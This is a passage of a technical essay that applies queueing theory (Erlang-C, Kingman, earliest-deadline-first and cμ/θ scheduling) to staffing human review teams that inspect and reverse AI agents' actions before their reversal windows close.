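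| Review times, all averaging 12 minutes | c² | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every review takes 12 minutes | 0 | 54 minutes |
| Memoryless | 1 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 99 in 100 take 9.7 minutes, 1 in 100 takes 4 hours | 3.6 | 4 hours 11 minutes |

The 4-hour reviews are 1% of the total but take 20% of her working time. An action that arrives during one waits 2 hours on average just for it to finish, as does everything else queued behind it. Her capacity and average speed are the same in every row, so a manager who tracked only those two figures would not see why the wait had grown.

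A shared queue reduces the effect, because one long review leaves nine reviewers free to carry on, but doesn't remove it. With the same mixture of review times and 45 arrivals an hour, 4-hour reviews occupy an average of 1.8 of the 10 reviewers, and I estimate roughly that they occupy three or more about a quarter of the time. When they occupy three, the other seven reviewers can complete only about 43 ordinary reviews an hour while nearly 45 arrive, so the backlog grows until a long review ends. A common approximation for teams multiplies the M/M/s average wait by the same factor, (1 + c²)/2, which raises it from 8 minutes to about 19. This is only a rough guide, because with several reviewers the wait depends on more than the average and variance of review times.

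*Queue & AI* applies the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to AI-assisted work and finds that waits can get longer even when the average task gets faster. In its main example, a manual task takes an hour with little variation. AI-assisted tasks take 51 minutes on average, but 15% contain errors that escape review and come back for lengthy correction. With one task arriving every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, manual work has the longer wait, because the manual team is then so close to capacity that the time saved on the average task outweighs the greater variation. The inputs are assumed, not measured, so the example shows only that the effect is possible. Even so, an organisation that gives its reviewers an AI assistant should probably record how long the slowest reviews take as well as the average.

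John Kingman extended the calculation in 1961 to arrivals that are not memoryless. For a single reviewer close to capacity, the average wait is approximately

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × m.

Here c_s² measures variation in review times, as before, and c_a² is the same measure for the gaps between arrivals. Memoryless arrivals have c_a² = 1, which reduces the formula to Pollaczek–Khinchine. If the gaps were more irregular, with c_a² = 4, the reviewer with her own inbox and memoryless review times would face an average wait of about 4 hours 30 minutes instead of 1 hour 48 minutes. Irregular arrivals lengthen the average wait as much as equally irregular review times do. Both formulas give only averages, and the share of actions that miss a deadline depends on the full distribution of waits.

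### Where the assumptions fail

All these results describe a queue that has settled into a stable pattern under a constant arrival rate, which can take a long time near capacity. Nguyen, Varma and Maguluri (2025), in *Finite-Time Behavior of the Erlang-C Model*, study how quickly an M/M/s queue approaches its long-run behaviour. When the spare capacity is no more than one reviewer's work, the rate of approach is (√C − √λ)² per hour, a result they credit to Zeifman (1991). For the team of 10, the remaining difference from long-run behaviour eventually shrinks by about 63% every 7.6 hours at 45 arrivals an hour, but only every 198 hours, or more than eight days, at 49. The 56% late share at 49 an hour is therefore a forecast for a team that has faced that arrival rate for weeks. In the first few days, a team would do better than this if it started with an empty queue and worse if it started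 with a large backlog.

Few organisations have a constant arrival rate even for a day. Suppose the agents' users work mostly in the daytime, so that 60 actions arrive per hour for 12 hours and 30 per hour for the 12 hours of night. The average is still 45, but the team is overloaded throughout the daytime. By evening the backlog is 120 actions and a new arrival waits 2 hours 24 minutes. The team then needs 6 hours of the night to clear it. If arrivals and reviews are treated as smooth flows, 66% of the day's actions miss a 30-minute window, compared with the 5.5% that Erlang's formula gives for a steady 45 an hour. No action comes near the 24-hour limit. A team with a short window therefore has to plan for its busiest hours, whereas a long window absorbs the daily cycle as easily as random variation.

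Erlang's formula, like the running example, also assumes that reviewers work at a constant pace. However, *Telephone Call Centers*, a research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes the behaviour of customers and employees in call centres as closely intertwined with performance. Expired actions also stay in the queue, so with 49 arrivals an hour and a 30-minute window, the team spends more than half its reviews on actions that nobody can still reverse. Discarding expired actions would free that time for reviewing others.

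The first assumption to fail is probably that actions arrive independently. An agent given one task may edit a dozen files within a minute, so its actions arrive in clusters even on an ordinary day. A manager can schedule more reviewers for the predictable busy hours of the daily cycle, but clusters can come at any time. Kingman's formula doesn't fully account for them, because it allows irregular gaps between arrivals but assumes that each gap is independent of the one before. In a cluster, one short gap follows another, so a backlog can build up much faster than c_a² implies.

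## Review order and the discarding of expired actions

The share of actions inspected in time depends partly on which action a reviewer takes next from the queue and on what the team does with actions whose usable window has already closed. A team can therefore meet more of its deadlines by changing these rules, without hiring anyone.

A free reviewer can take the oldest action (arrival order), the latest arrival (newest first), or the action whose window closes soonest (earliest deadline first). If every window has the same length, the oldest action is also the next to expire, so arrival order and earliest deadline first are identical. Under any of the three orders, the team can keep expired actions in the queue or discard them so that reviewers spend no time on them. This comparison counts all actions equally, but a team that can tell risky actions from harmless ones has reason to depart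 from all three orders.

### What discarding saves

Suppose every action has a reversal window of the same length, D, and the team reviews actions in the order they arrive. An action misses its deadline if the queue is so long when it arrives that it must wait longer than D. If arrivals are memoryless, the share of actions that miss their deadline equals the share of time the queue is that long.

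A late spell begins when one more arrival pushes the wait past D. When all 10 reviewers are busy, each waiting action adds an average of 1/C hours, or 1.2 minutes, to the wait of every action behind it. Because review times are memoryless, the wait at the start of a spell also exceeds D by an average of 1.2 minutes.

If the team keeps expired actions, new arrivals go on lengthening the queue during the spell. Each hour of work takes an hour off the wait, but λ arrivals at 1/C hours each put ρ hours back. The excess therefore shrinks at a net rate of 1 − ρ, and the average spell lasts

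(1/C) / (1 − ρ) = 1/(C − λ).

Without discarding, the average spell lasts 12 minutes at 45 arrivals an hour and an hour at 49. If the team discards expired actions, actions that arrive during the spell never reach a reviewer, so they don't add to the wait. The average spell then lasts 1/C, or 1.2 minutes, at either arrival rate.

Between late spells, the two queues behave in the same way. Discarding therefore multiplies the time in late spells by 1 − ρ and leaves the rest unchanged. If P is the late share without discarding, the late share with discarding is

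(1 − ρ)P / ((1 − ρ)P + 1 − P) = (1 − ρ)P / (1 − ρP).

At 45 arrivals an hour and a 30-minute window, P is 5.5% and the formula gives a late share of 0.6% with discarding, so the team misses about 6 deadlines a day instead of 59. At 49 an hour, discarding cuts the late share from 56% to 2.5%, or from about 660 misses a day to 30. When P is small, the formula's denominator is close to 1, so discarding divides the late share by roughly 1/(1 − ρ), which is 10 at a load of 0.9 and 50 at 0.98. At 49 an hour the load is 0.98, but discarding divides the late share by only about 22 because P is large.

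Queueing theorists have long studied "impatient" customers, who give up after a fixed wait. D. Y. Barrer published "Queueing with impatient customers and ordered service" in 1957, and *Stationarity of pure delay systems and queues with impatient customers* follows Barrer's notation for customers who leave unless their service begins in time. Boots and Tijms (1999), in *A Multiserver Queueing System with Impatient Customers*, cite Barrer's paper and give a simple solution for the share of customers lost with several servers. The solution is exact for memoryless service times, and they call it "an excellent heuristic" for others. A companion paper, *An M/M/c queue with impatient customers* (2001), derives the already known loss formula by a probabilistic argument.

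A reviewer can skip expired actions when their turn comes, so the team doesn't need software that deletes each one the instant its window closes, provided that skipping takes no time. Zhang uses the same device in his mathematics, where a caller who has hung up stays in a "virtual buffer" until an operator would have answered, then leaves without using any of the operator's time.

### Newest first

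Changing the order of review doesn't change the average wait if the team keeps expired actions in the queue and cannot tell long reviews from short ones. The average backlog is the same whether the team reviews actions in arrival order or newest first, so by Little's law the average wait is too. At 45 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 8 minutes in both orders.

The waits are distributed very differently, though. Under newest first, an action that finds all the reviewers busy must wait until the team has started everything that arrived after it. Most such actions wait only a minute or two, but a few disappear under one new arrival after another and wait for hours. The length of this wait, t, has the probability density

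e^(−(λ+C)t) × I₁(2t√(λC)) / (t√ρ),

where I₁ is a modified Bessel function, available in spreadsheets as BESSELI. At 45 arrivals an hour, the chance that the wait exceeds 30 minutes is 7.4%. Multiplying this by the 67% chance of having to wait at all gives a late share of 5.0%.

Discarding helps much less here. It cannot change the 7.4%, because with equal windows any action that arrives after another also expires after it. But reviewers no longer spend quiet periods on expired actions, so all 10 are busy 55% of the time instead of 67%, and the late share falls to 4.1%.

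The same calculations at other arrival rates give the following shares of actions that miss a 30-minute window.

| Arrivals per hour | Arrival order, expired kept | Arrival order, expired discarded | Newest first, expired kept | Newest first, expired discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 45 | 5.5% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 48 | 32% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| 49 | 56% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
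| 55 | All, eventually | 9.6% | 16% | 13% |

When expired actions are discarded, reviewing in arrival order misses fewer deadlines than reviewing newest first in every row. When they stay in the queue, arrival order is still better at 40 arrivals an hour, but newest first is far better close to capacity, where it leaves the expired actions at the bottom of the pile. A team whose software can't filter out expired actions should probably switch to newest first when its queue nears capacity.

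That advice depends on the window being short. With a 24-hour window, 49 arrivals an hour and no discarding, newest first would miss about 0.8% of deadlines, or 9 a day, while arrival order would miss practically none. In arrival order, every action waits a few hours while a chance backlog clears. Newest first concentrates nearly all the waiting on a few actions, and some of them pass their deadlines before they are reviewed.

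### The same share, reviewed at different ages

The loss formula covers only loads below 1, because P has no useful value in a queue that grows without limit. *Extension of the loss probability formula to an overloaded queue* (2018) covers the overloaded case. The late-spell reasoning still works for the team in the example as long as the team discards expired actions, since its queue then can't hold more than one window's arrivals. At 50 actions an hour, a load of exactly 1, the team would miss 3.4% of 30-minute deadlines. At 55 an hour it would miss 9.6%, close to the 9.1% that the ceiling C/λ makes unavoidable. The gap between the two figures arises because a queue with a 30-minute window occasionally runs empty and leaves reviewers idle, and it practically vanishes with a 24-hour window.

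If actions are reviewed in arrival order, reaching the ceiling means reviewing almost all of them late in their windows. *Design Heuristic for Parallel Many Server Systems* (Adan, Boon and Weiss, 2018) describes a large, overloaded service that takes customers in order of arrival. Those who are served all wait about the same time, W, and the fraction (ρ − 1)/ρ whose patience is shorter than W leave unserved. If all customers have equal patience, W must settle at that limit, because with a shorter wait nobody would leave and the queue would keep growing.

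For the team with 55 arrivals an hour and a 24-hour window, actions that get a review in the random model wait an average of 23 hours and 48 minutes. On average, reviewers start with 12 minutes of the usable window left.

Reviewing the newest actions first also gets 91% of actions reviewed in time, but the waits are very different. These actions wait an average of 12 minutes, and half wait no more than about 70 seconds. The other 9% wait behind newer arrivals until they expire.

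In a long overload with a long window, the two orders miss the same number of deadlines. But a late undo may destroy more of other people's work, and some windows close early without warning. Both are reasons to prefer newest first during such an overload.

Arrival order has the advantage once the overload ends. In the 20-day overload described earlier, when arrivals ran at 55 an hour and then fell to 45, the team missed 24,000 deadlines by reviewing in arrival order and keeping expired actions. Discarding expired actions would reduce that to 1,200, the fewest possible in any order. The team would enter the quieter period with a day's worth of actions waiting and could review most of them before they expired.

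By the same smooth-flow arithmetic, reviewing the newest actions first would miss the deadline for about 2,340 actions. The team would leave 5 actions an hour unreviewed for 20 days, or 2,400 in all. When arrivals dropped, it would use its 5 spare reviews an hour to work backward through the backlog, starting with the most recent action. After 12 hours it would have reviewed 60 of these actions in time, and the next ones would already be 24 hours old.

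### Actions with different windows

An agent that both edits databases and sends money takes actions with very different reversal windows. Suppose 100 actions with 24-hour windows have just entered the queue when 25 with 1-hour windows arrive, and nothing else arrives for the next few hours.

If the team of 10 reviews actions in arrival order, it needs two hours for the first 100, and by then the 25 urgent actions have all expired. Discarding them saves half an hour of reviewing but doesn't prevent the missed deadlines. If the team takes the earliest deadline first, it does the same amount of work as reviewing all 125 in arrival order and misses no deadlines. It starts all 25 urgent reviews within the first half hour. The other 100 wait half an hour longer than in arrival order, and the last of them starts after about two and a half hours, with more than 21 hours to spare.

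Reviewing the newest actions first would also save the 25, but only because they happened to arrive last. If they had arrived just before the 100, that order would lose all 25, while reviewing in order of arrival would lose none. Reviewing the actions with the earliest deadlines first reaches every action in time in both cases.

To use this order, the team needs a deadline on every record. A default such as Snowflake's 24 hours is easy to attach automatically. The deadline for cancelling a remittance is harder to set because the right to cancel can end as soon as the money is collected. In such cases, the team could enter the earliest time the window is likely to close. An action with no usable window, such as an email already sent, shouldn't enter the live queue, because it would go straight to the front.

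Keeping expired actions is particularly harmful under earliest deadline first, because an action whose deadline passed yesterday is reviewed before one whose deadline is in 10 minutes. Suppose 150 actions with 1-hour windows and 50 with 2-hour windows arrive together, and the team reviews about 50 of the first group before they expire. If it keeps the other 100, it spends the next two hours on them and misses the entire second group. If it discards the expired actions, it reviews the second group in time, which raises the number of actions reviewed before their deadlines from about 50 to about 100.

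Earliest deadline first works well without discarding when the aim is to minimise the worst lateness. This order was already known to do so on a single processor that can interrupt its tasks, and *On optimal lateness and tardiness scheduling in real-time systems* (1992) extends the result to an unlimited number of tasks. Minimising the worst lateness is sensible when a late job is still worth doing, as with a report that loses value gradually. But if an action becomes irreversible at a fixed moment, a review one minute too late is no better for undoing it than one a day too late.

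### Why earliest deadline first loses the least work

*Heavy Traffic Analysis for EDF Queues with Reneging* (Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues, 2011) proves that serving the customer with the earliest deadline first (EDF), and discarding customers whose deadlines have passed, loses no more work than any other order. The model has a single server, who can interrupt one customer for a more urgent one and resume later without losing time or progress. A customer whose service is incomplete at its deadline leaves the queue, or "reneges", even if it is being served at the time, and the service it still needed counts as lost work.

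The proof changes any other policy into earliest deadline first, one decision at a time. It starts at the first moment when the other policy serves a customer i while a customer j with an earlier deadline is waiting. Customer j gets the time that the policy would have spent on i, until j is finished or expires, and i gets the time that the policy would later have spent on j. Customer i can use that time because it comes before j's deadline, and therefore before i's. At every point in time, the two customers together lose no more work than under the original policy.

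A similar step handles a rival schedule that leaves the server idle while customers wait. Serving the most urgent customer during that time can't increase the lost work. Only finitely many customers can arrive by any given time, so a finite number of these changes turns the rival schedule into earliest deadline first, and none of them increases the lost work.

This argument holds for any sequence of arrivals, including one with severe bursts, and doesn't depend on how long service takes. The server needs to know only the deadlines of the customers present, so it doesn't have to forecast anything. When all windows are equal, arrival order with discarding therefore never loses more work than newest first.

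However, minimizing lost work doesn't always minimize the number of lost cases. Suppose a single reviewer has one case that takes 60 minutes and must be finished within 62, and five that take 12 minutes each and must be finished within 65. Under earliest deadline first, she completes the long case and has 5 minutes left for the others, so she loses five cases and 55 minutes of work. If she took the short ones first, she would complete all five and lose only the long case, with 58 minutes of work undone. Earliest deadline first loses less work, consistent with the theorem, but most teams would presumably rather lose one case than five.

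She can get that result only if she knows in advance how long each review will take. When reviewers can't tell, earliest deadline first also loses the fewest customers under suitable assumptions. Panwar, Towsley and Wolf (1988), in *Optimal scheduling policies for a class of queues with customer deadlines*, study deadlines for the beginning of service, which is how the usable window works. Decreusefond and Moyal (2008), in *Fluid limit of a heavily loaded EDF queue with impatient customers*, say that earliest deadline first was proved in 1988 to lose the fewest customers in a random environment. Kruk and colleagues report that Panwar and Towsley proved a version in 1992 for several servers with memoryless service times and any pattern of arrivals. That setting is closer to the team of 10 than a single server who can switch between customers without penalty.

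A reviewer who stops partway through a case may have to reread much of it later, so reviewers on a real team would probably finish each case before starting another. If some reversal windows last only a few minutes, it may then help to keep one reviewer free. Otherwise, an urgent action could arrive just after all 10 reviewers had started cases that could have waited all day.

### Estimating the loss when windows differ

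The loss formula for equal windows doesn't apply to a mixture, but Kruk and colleagues derive approximations that do, for a single server with a load close to 1. Write D̄ for the average window, and α and β for the standard deviations of the gaps between arrivals and of the service times. Let σ² = λ(α² + β²) and θ = 2(1 − ρ)/σ². Under earliest deadline first,

late share of work without discarding ≈ e^(−θD̄),

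lost share of work with discarding ≈ e^(−θD̄) × (1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − e^(−θD̄))).

These formulas depend on the windows only through their average length. Near capacity, a mixture of short and long windows therefore loses about as much work as a queue whose windows all have the average length, provided even the shortest windows are much longer than a typical service time. At a load of exactly 1, discarding expired actions reduces the loss to about σ²/(2D̄), whereas almost all the work is eventually late without it.

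Treating the team of 10 as one reviewer who works ten times as fast gives a rough check. With 49 arrivals an hour and a 30-minute window, this approximation puts the share of actions that miss the window at 61% without discarding and 3.1% with it. The more exact figures for the team are 56% and 2.5%, so the approximation is slightly pessimistic but good enough for planning.

Kruk and colleagues tested the formulas in a simulation at a load of 0.98, with a billion arrivals per case. Service took 1.96 time units on average, and customers' windows were spread evenly between 5 units and an upper limit of up to 200. With memoryless service times, the simulated and predicted losses agreed almost perfectly. With constant service times, the formulas slightly overestimated the loss.

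For long windows, they report that discarding reduced the work that missed its deadline by a factor of 40 to 50. Their approximation gives this factor as (1 − e^(−θD̄)) × ρ/(1 − ρ), which cannot exceed 49 at this load, or 9 at a load of 0.9. At the longest average window in the simulation, 102.5 units, it comes to about 32 for memoryless service and 43 for constant service, so the range of 40 to 50 is best read as the gain a system approaches as its windows get longer.

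The share of customers lost can be larger than the share of work lost, because a customer who leaves during service has already received part of it. For memoryless arrivals, Kruk and colleagues estimate that the two shares are about equal when service times are also memoryless, but that the share of customers is twice the share of work when every service takes the same time. They derive this informally for equal windows, and their simulations with unequal windows support it. A half-finished review doesn't undo anything, so the higher figure, the share of customers lost, is the relevant one for a team with standardised reviews.

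Later work is closer to the conditions of a review team. The references in *Fluid limits for earliest-deadline-first networks* (2020) include papers by Atar, Biswas and Kaspi on servers that finish each job before starting another (2015) and on queues with many servers (2018). Both papers approximate the queue as a smooth flow, so they are likely to be more useful for a large, overloaded team than for 10 people working slightly below capacity.

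### What to do with expired actions

Discarding expired actions could hide mistakes if nothing further were done with them. If an agent deleted the wrong table, nobody reviewed the record in time, and the software then removed the case from the queue, the organisation might never learn what happened to its data.

But the team only has to remove expired actions from the live queue, and can move them to a separate list where they no longer delay anything that someone could still undo. People can often limit the damage from an action after its reversal window has closed, for example by rebuilding the table from other records, asking a supplier for a refund or warning the customers affected. These jobs can also be urgent, but they take different skills and much longer than 12 minutes, so they may need different staff.

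The list can also help prevent further errors. If an expired action was wrong because of a fault in the agent's instructions, the same fault may have produced other wrong actions in the past few hours. Some of those could still be reversible, and a reviewer who recognised the pattern could search for them.

With 45 arrivals an hour and a 30-minute window, only about 6 actions a day would go onto the list. The team has time for more than 100 extra reviews a day, so it could inspect all 6 during quiet periods, preferably when several reviewers are free, so that a new arrival doesn't have to wait.

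At 55 arrivals an hour, about 127 actions a day would expire and reviewers would almost never be idle. The team could still reserve one review an hour for a random sample of the expired actions. That would give 168 cases a week, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 3 percentage points. It would displace 24 live reviews a day, or just under 2% of the day's arrivals. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who chose the cases that looked suspicious would overestimate the error rate.

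Managers also need to change what they monitor when a team starts discarding expired actions. A growing backlog is a clear sign of overload if these actions stay in the queue, but once the team discards them, the backlog levels off even under overload. At a load of 1.1, it levels off at about 1,320 live actions with a 24-hour window and at fewer than 30 with a 30-minute window. The smaller backlog would look healthy on a dashboard even while 1 action in 10 expired unreviewed. The number of actions that expire each day is a more reliable warning, and the organisation should report it alongside the number reviewed.

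## Reviewing the riskiest actions first

The review orders compared so far ignore risk. A team that first reviews the actions most likely to be wrong can catch many more errors without reviewing more actions.

Suppose 120 actions arrive per hour, which is a load of 2.4 on the team of 10. Forty of these have a 5% chance each of being wrong, and the other 80 have a 0.5% chance each. The riskier actions average 2 errors an hour and the rest average 0.4. Assume for now that reviewers recognise every error they see and that every undo works.

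| Order of review | Riskier actions reviewed per hour | Other actions reviewed per hour | Share inspected in time | Errors caught per hour | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order, expired discarded | 16.7 | 33.3 | 42% | 1.00 | 42% |
| Riskiest first | 40 | 10 | 42% | 2.05 | 85% |

The result holds for a short window as well as a long one. The riskier actions take up only 80% of the team's capacity, which leaves them 10 reviews an hour of spare capacity. The other actions delay them at most until one reviewer becomes free. The riskier actions therefore wait 6 minutes on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 wait longer than 30 minutes.

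An action's risk depends on both the chance of an error and the loss it would cause. A 0.5% chance of destroying data worth $1 million is an expected loss of $5,000, while a 5% chance of sending $1,000 to the wrong person is an expected loss of $50. A team that ranked these two actions by the chance of error alone would review the payment first, even though its expected loss is 100 times smaller.

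### Harm that accrues and harm that becomes permanent

The right order also depends on when the harm happens. If an agent publishes a discount that is too generous, the shop loses money every hour until the offer ends or someone withdraws it. A mistaken deletion may do no harm while the old copy exists, but the data is permanently lost once that copy expires.

These two kinds of harm require different review orders, as a small example shows. Suppose one reviewer is free, each review takes 12 minutes, and nothing else will arrive for a while. Action A has a 5% chance of being wrong and 24 hours left in its usable window. Action B has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and 6 minutes left. If both actions are discounts, a wrong one costs $1,000 an hour. If both are deletions, a wrong one costs $10,000 unless someone reverses it. The table gives the expected loss from making one action wait for the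 other.

| Order of review | Discounts (harm accrues hourly) | Deletions (harm becomes permanent) |
|---|---|---|
| A first | $0.50 | $50 |
| B first | $10 | $0 |

For the discounts, the reviewer should start with A. Every hour A waits costs an expected $50, whereas B costs $5 an hour and is about to end anyway. For the deletions, she should start with B, because A will still be reversible in 12 minutes and B won't.

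Many actions cause both kinds of harm. A wrong permission setting may expose more customer records each hour and become harder to trace once the access logs expire.

### Ranking by harm per hour

The standard rule for harm that accrues is the cμ rule, under which the reviewer takes the action with the largest product of c and μ. Here c is the expected harm per hour of waiting, and μ is the number of such reviews one reviewer can complete in an hour. Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2010), in *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, trace the rule to Smith (1956), who worked with a fixed list of jobs, and to Cox and Smith (1961), who allowed random arrivals.

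The reason for multiplying by μ is that a long review makes everything else wait. Suppose two actions are waiting. If action 1 goes first, action 2 waits an extra 1/μ₁ hours, at a cost of c₂/μ₁. If action 2 goes first, the extra cost is c₁/μ₂. Taking action 1 first is cheaper when

c₂/μ₁ < c₁/μ₂, which is the same as c₁μ₁ > c₂μ₂.

For example, one action might cause an expected $100 of harm an hour and take 30 minutes to review, so its cμ is 200. Another might cause $60 an hour and take 12 minutes, so its cμ is 300. If the second is reviewed first, the two cause $82 of harm before both reviews are finished, compared with $92 in the opposite order. The second action should go first, even though it causes less harm per hour, because its review is much shorter.

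Cox and Smith proved the rule for a single server with memoryless arrivals and any distribution of service times. They also assumed that harm grows in proportion to the wait and that every customer stays until served. Under those conditions, the order of review affects only how long each action waits. The rule doesn't account for deadlines because no action expires.

In the example, A has a cμ of 250 and B has 25, so a reviewer following the rule would take A first in both cases, which is right for the discounts but wrong for the deletions.

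### When the team can't reach everything

In a lasting overload, some actions never get reviewed, and the harm each one does depends on how long its effects continue. Atar and colleagues extended the cμ rule to this case by dividing cμ by θ, the rate at which waiting customers give up (a different quantity from the θ in Kruk and colleagues' formulas). For a review queue, 1/θ is the average length of the window. The reviewer then picks the action with the largest cμ/θ.

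The derivation treats the queue as a smooth flow. Suppose actions of type i arrive at rate λᵢ and occupy zᵢ reviewers on average, and qᵢ of them are waiting. In a steady state, arrivals must equal reviews plus expiries:

λᵢ = μᵢzᵢ + θᵢqᵢ.

Solving for qᵢ and multiplying by cᵢ gives the hourly harm from this type:

cᵢqᵢ = cᵢλᵢ/θᵢ − (cᵢμᵢ/θᵢ)zᵢ.

The first term is the harm if nobody reviews these actions. Each reviewer who works on them reduces that harm by cᵢμᵢ/θᵢ per hour. The team therefore minimizes harm by fully staffing the type with the highest cμ/θ, then the next highest, until it runs out of reviewers.

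The two rules can disagree. Suppose an agent issues one-hour discounts with an expected loss of $50 an hour and one-day discounts with an expected loss of $10 an hour, and each review takes 12 minutes. The cμ rule ranks the one-hour discounts first, with a score of 250 to 50, while the cμ/θ rule ranks the one-day discounts first, with a score of 1,200 to 250. If the team has time to reach both, the cμ rule is right, because a 12-minute delay costs $10 for the one-hour discount and only $2 for the one-day discount. If the team can reach only one, it should choose the one-day discount, which would lose $240 if left alone, while the one-hour discount would lose $50.

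Atar and colleagues prove that the cμ/θ rule comes close to the lowest possible cost for a large, overloaded team when arrivals, service times and customers' patience are all memoryless, whether or not servers can interrupt a job. Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2011) prove a similar result for long-run average cost in *On the asymptotic optimality of the cμ/θ rule under ergodic cost*.

Memoryless patience describes a reversal window poorly, because it implies that an action with a 24-hour window still has 24 hours left on average after waiting for 23. Long, Shimkin and colleagues remove this assumption in *Dynamic scheduling of multiclass many-server queues with abandonment*. They propose three policies that work for any distribution of patience, again for a large system treated as a smooth flow.

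For the discounts in the first example, the cμ/θ rule correctly ranks A far above B. A scores 6,000, while B scores 2.5 if all windows of its type last 6 minutes and 600 if they last 24 hours.

### When losses become permanent

Atar and colleagues also allow a fixed penalty for each customer who gives up, which matches the deletions. Write L for the expected loss when an action's window closes. Type i then causes θᵢqᵢLᵢ of extra harm an hour, as if cᵢ had risen by θᵢLᵢ. The index becomes

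(c + θL)μ/θ = cμ/θ + Lμ.

If waiting itself does no harm, c is zero and the index is just Lμ, which doesn't depend on the length of the window. For the two deletions, A scores 2,500 and B scores 250, so the reviewer would take A first and let B expire, at an expected cost of $50 that she could easily have avoided.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only lasting overloads. In the opening example, the team reviews all 40 of the riskier actions each hour and has time for 10 of the other 80. If a reviewer chooses a low-risk action because it is about to expire, she uses one of those 10 reviews, and a different low-risk action expires later. The total loss is the same, so the deadline doesn't matter. On a quiet day the team has time to review both actions, and it wastes that time if it ignores the deadline.

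Veselý, Chrobak and colleagues (2018), in *A φ-Competitive Algorithm for Scheduling Packets with Deadlines*, describe a way to account for both risk and deadlines. They study network switches, which send one data packet at a time and drop packets that miss their deadlines. The switch considers waiting packets from most to least valuable, and adds each one to a plan if every packet in the plan could still meet its deadline.

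A review team could do the same with actions if all reviews take about the same time. A and B would both fit into the plan, and the reviewer could start with B. If a third action with an expected loss of $40 also had 6 minutes left, it would be left out, because only one review fits into that time and B has the larger expected loss. In a heavy overload, only the actions with large expected losses would stay in the plan.

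### Waiting for better information

Both cμ and cμ/θ assume that the team knows how much harm an action does per hour. Often the team doesn't know this at first but learns more over time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) studies this problem in content moderation.

Social media platforms use AI models to remove posts that clearly break the rules and send ambiguous ones to human reviewers. An ambiguous post stays visible while it waits, so the harm it does is roughly the number of people who see it, if it does break the rules. Nobody knows in advance whether it will spread. Gocmen and colleagues describe three existing ways to rank the queue:

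| Rule | What it puts first | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| pViolating | The highest probability of breaking the rules | In use at LinkedIn |
| Velocity | That probability times views in the last period | In use at Meta |
| pIV | That probability times predicted remaining views | Considered in work on a simulator of Meta's review system |

Velocity is a practical version of the cμ rule and pIV of the cμ/θ rule. A simple example shows how both can go wrong. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and the team can review one post. A text post costs 2 per period for five periods. A video costs 3 in its first period. After that, half of all videos cost nothing more, and the other half go viral and cost 6 in each of the next four periods. The team can't tell the two kinds of video apart until the second period.

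A new video does more harm than a text post now (3 against 2) and more in total on average (15 against 10). Whether the team ranks items by current harm or by expected total harm, it reviews every video on arrival and never reaches the text posts, which do an average of 10 units of harm per period. Half of those reviews go to videos that were about to become harmless. If the team waits one period before reviewing each video, it can review only the viral ones and use the other half of its reviews on text posts. Each video then does 3 units of harm and half the text posts do 10, which averages 8 per period.

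Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into a general index by putting a price, γ, on a review. They compare the choice to that of a skier who can rent equipment each day or pay once to buy it. Reviewing a post now costs γ, like buying. Leaving it costs the harm of this period, c(i), plus whatever it costs to deal with the post later, V_f(γ, i), where i stands for everything the team knows about the post so far. The lowest expected cost is

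V(γ, i) = min{γ, c(i) + V_f(γ, i)},

and the index is the cost of leaving the post for now:

index(i) = c(i) + V_f(γ*, i).

The future cost of a post can never exceed the price, because the team can always review it later. This is how the index allows for the value of waiting. The price γ* balances the demand for reviews with the supply. In the example, γ* is 10, which gives the following ranking.

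| Post | Cost this period | Expected later cost, at a price of 10 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video that has gone viral | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| New text post | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| New video | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Video that has become harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking reproduces the better strategy. The same price shows that no strategy can average less than 8 in harm. If the team could buy any number of reviews at 10 each, the lowest total of review charges and harm for one new text post and one new video would be 10 + 8 = 18. One review per period accounts for at most 10 of that total, so at least 8 must be harm.

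Gocmen and colleagues prove that, for large systems, the gap between this method and the best possible one grows roughly with the square root of the system's size. In an overloaded system, total harm grows in proportion to size, so the gap becomes small relative to the total. But the bound has a constant in the thousands, so it is of little use for a team of 10, and the simulations are more useful evidence.

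The full index is hard to compute for billions of posts, so they tested a simpler version. It adds a post's views from the last period to a prediction of its remaining views, then multiplies the sum by the probability that the post is a violation. The prediction excludes any remaining views above a fixed cap. They ran it on the real daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, with violation probabilities drawn at random. About 100 posts arrived per period, and reviewers could inspect between 1% and 20% of them.

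The new ranking led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating posts than Velocity or pIV. A platform could match those two rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The saving in hours is larger than the reduction in views, probably because a few viral posts account for much of the harm and the last reviews of the day prevent little of it. The cap also made the predictions more accurate, since a model no longer had to estimate how far an extremely popular video would spread.

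The new ranking reduced violating views by 0.6% to 6% on artificial data designed to resemble users' posts, and the improvement was weaker for online advertisements. A version given the true future views did much better than the practical rules, so improving predictions could help more than improving the ranking formula. The study includes no live results from any platform. Two of the four authors work at Meta, which sponsored the research.

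AI agents' actions could offer similar opportunities. A change to a rarely visited web page may do no harm until traffic picks up, and an automated test may show within an hour whether a code change works. A reviewer can wait for such information if it arrives well before the window closes, but not if the harm is immediate or the window is short.

### Actions that nobody reviews

When the team has enough capacity, giving some actions priority makes the others wait longer, but they still get reviewed. At 45 actions an hour, the average wait is 8 minutes in arrival order. If 15 of the 45 have priority, they wait about 1 minute on average and the other 30 wait about 11.5 minutes.

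In an overload, the low-ranked actions may never be reviewed. Atar and colleagues describe their rule as "effectively starving the lower service classes", and in their model this keeps the total cost low. In the opening example, 70 low-risk actions expire each hour, or 1,680 a day, about 8 of which are errors. If the riskier actions increased from 40 an hour to 50 or more, the team would have no time for the others.

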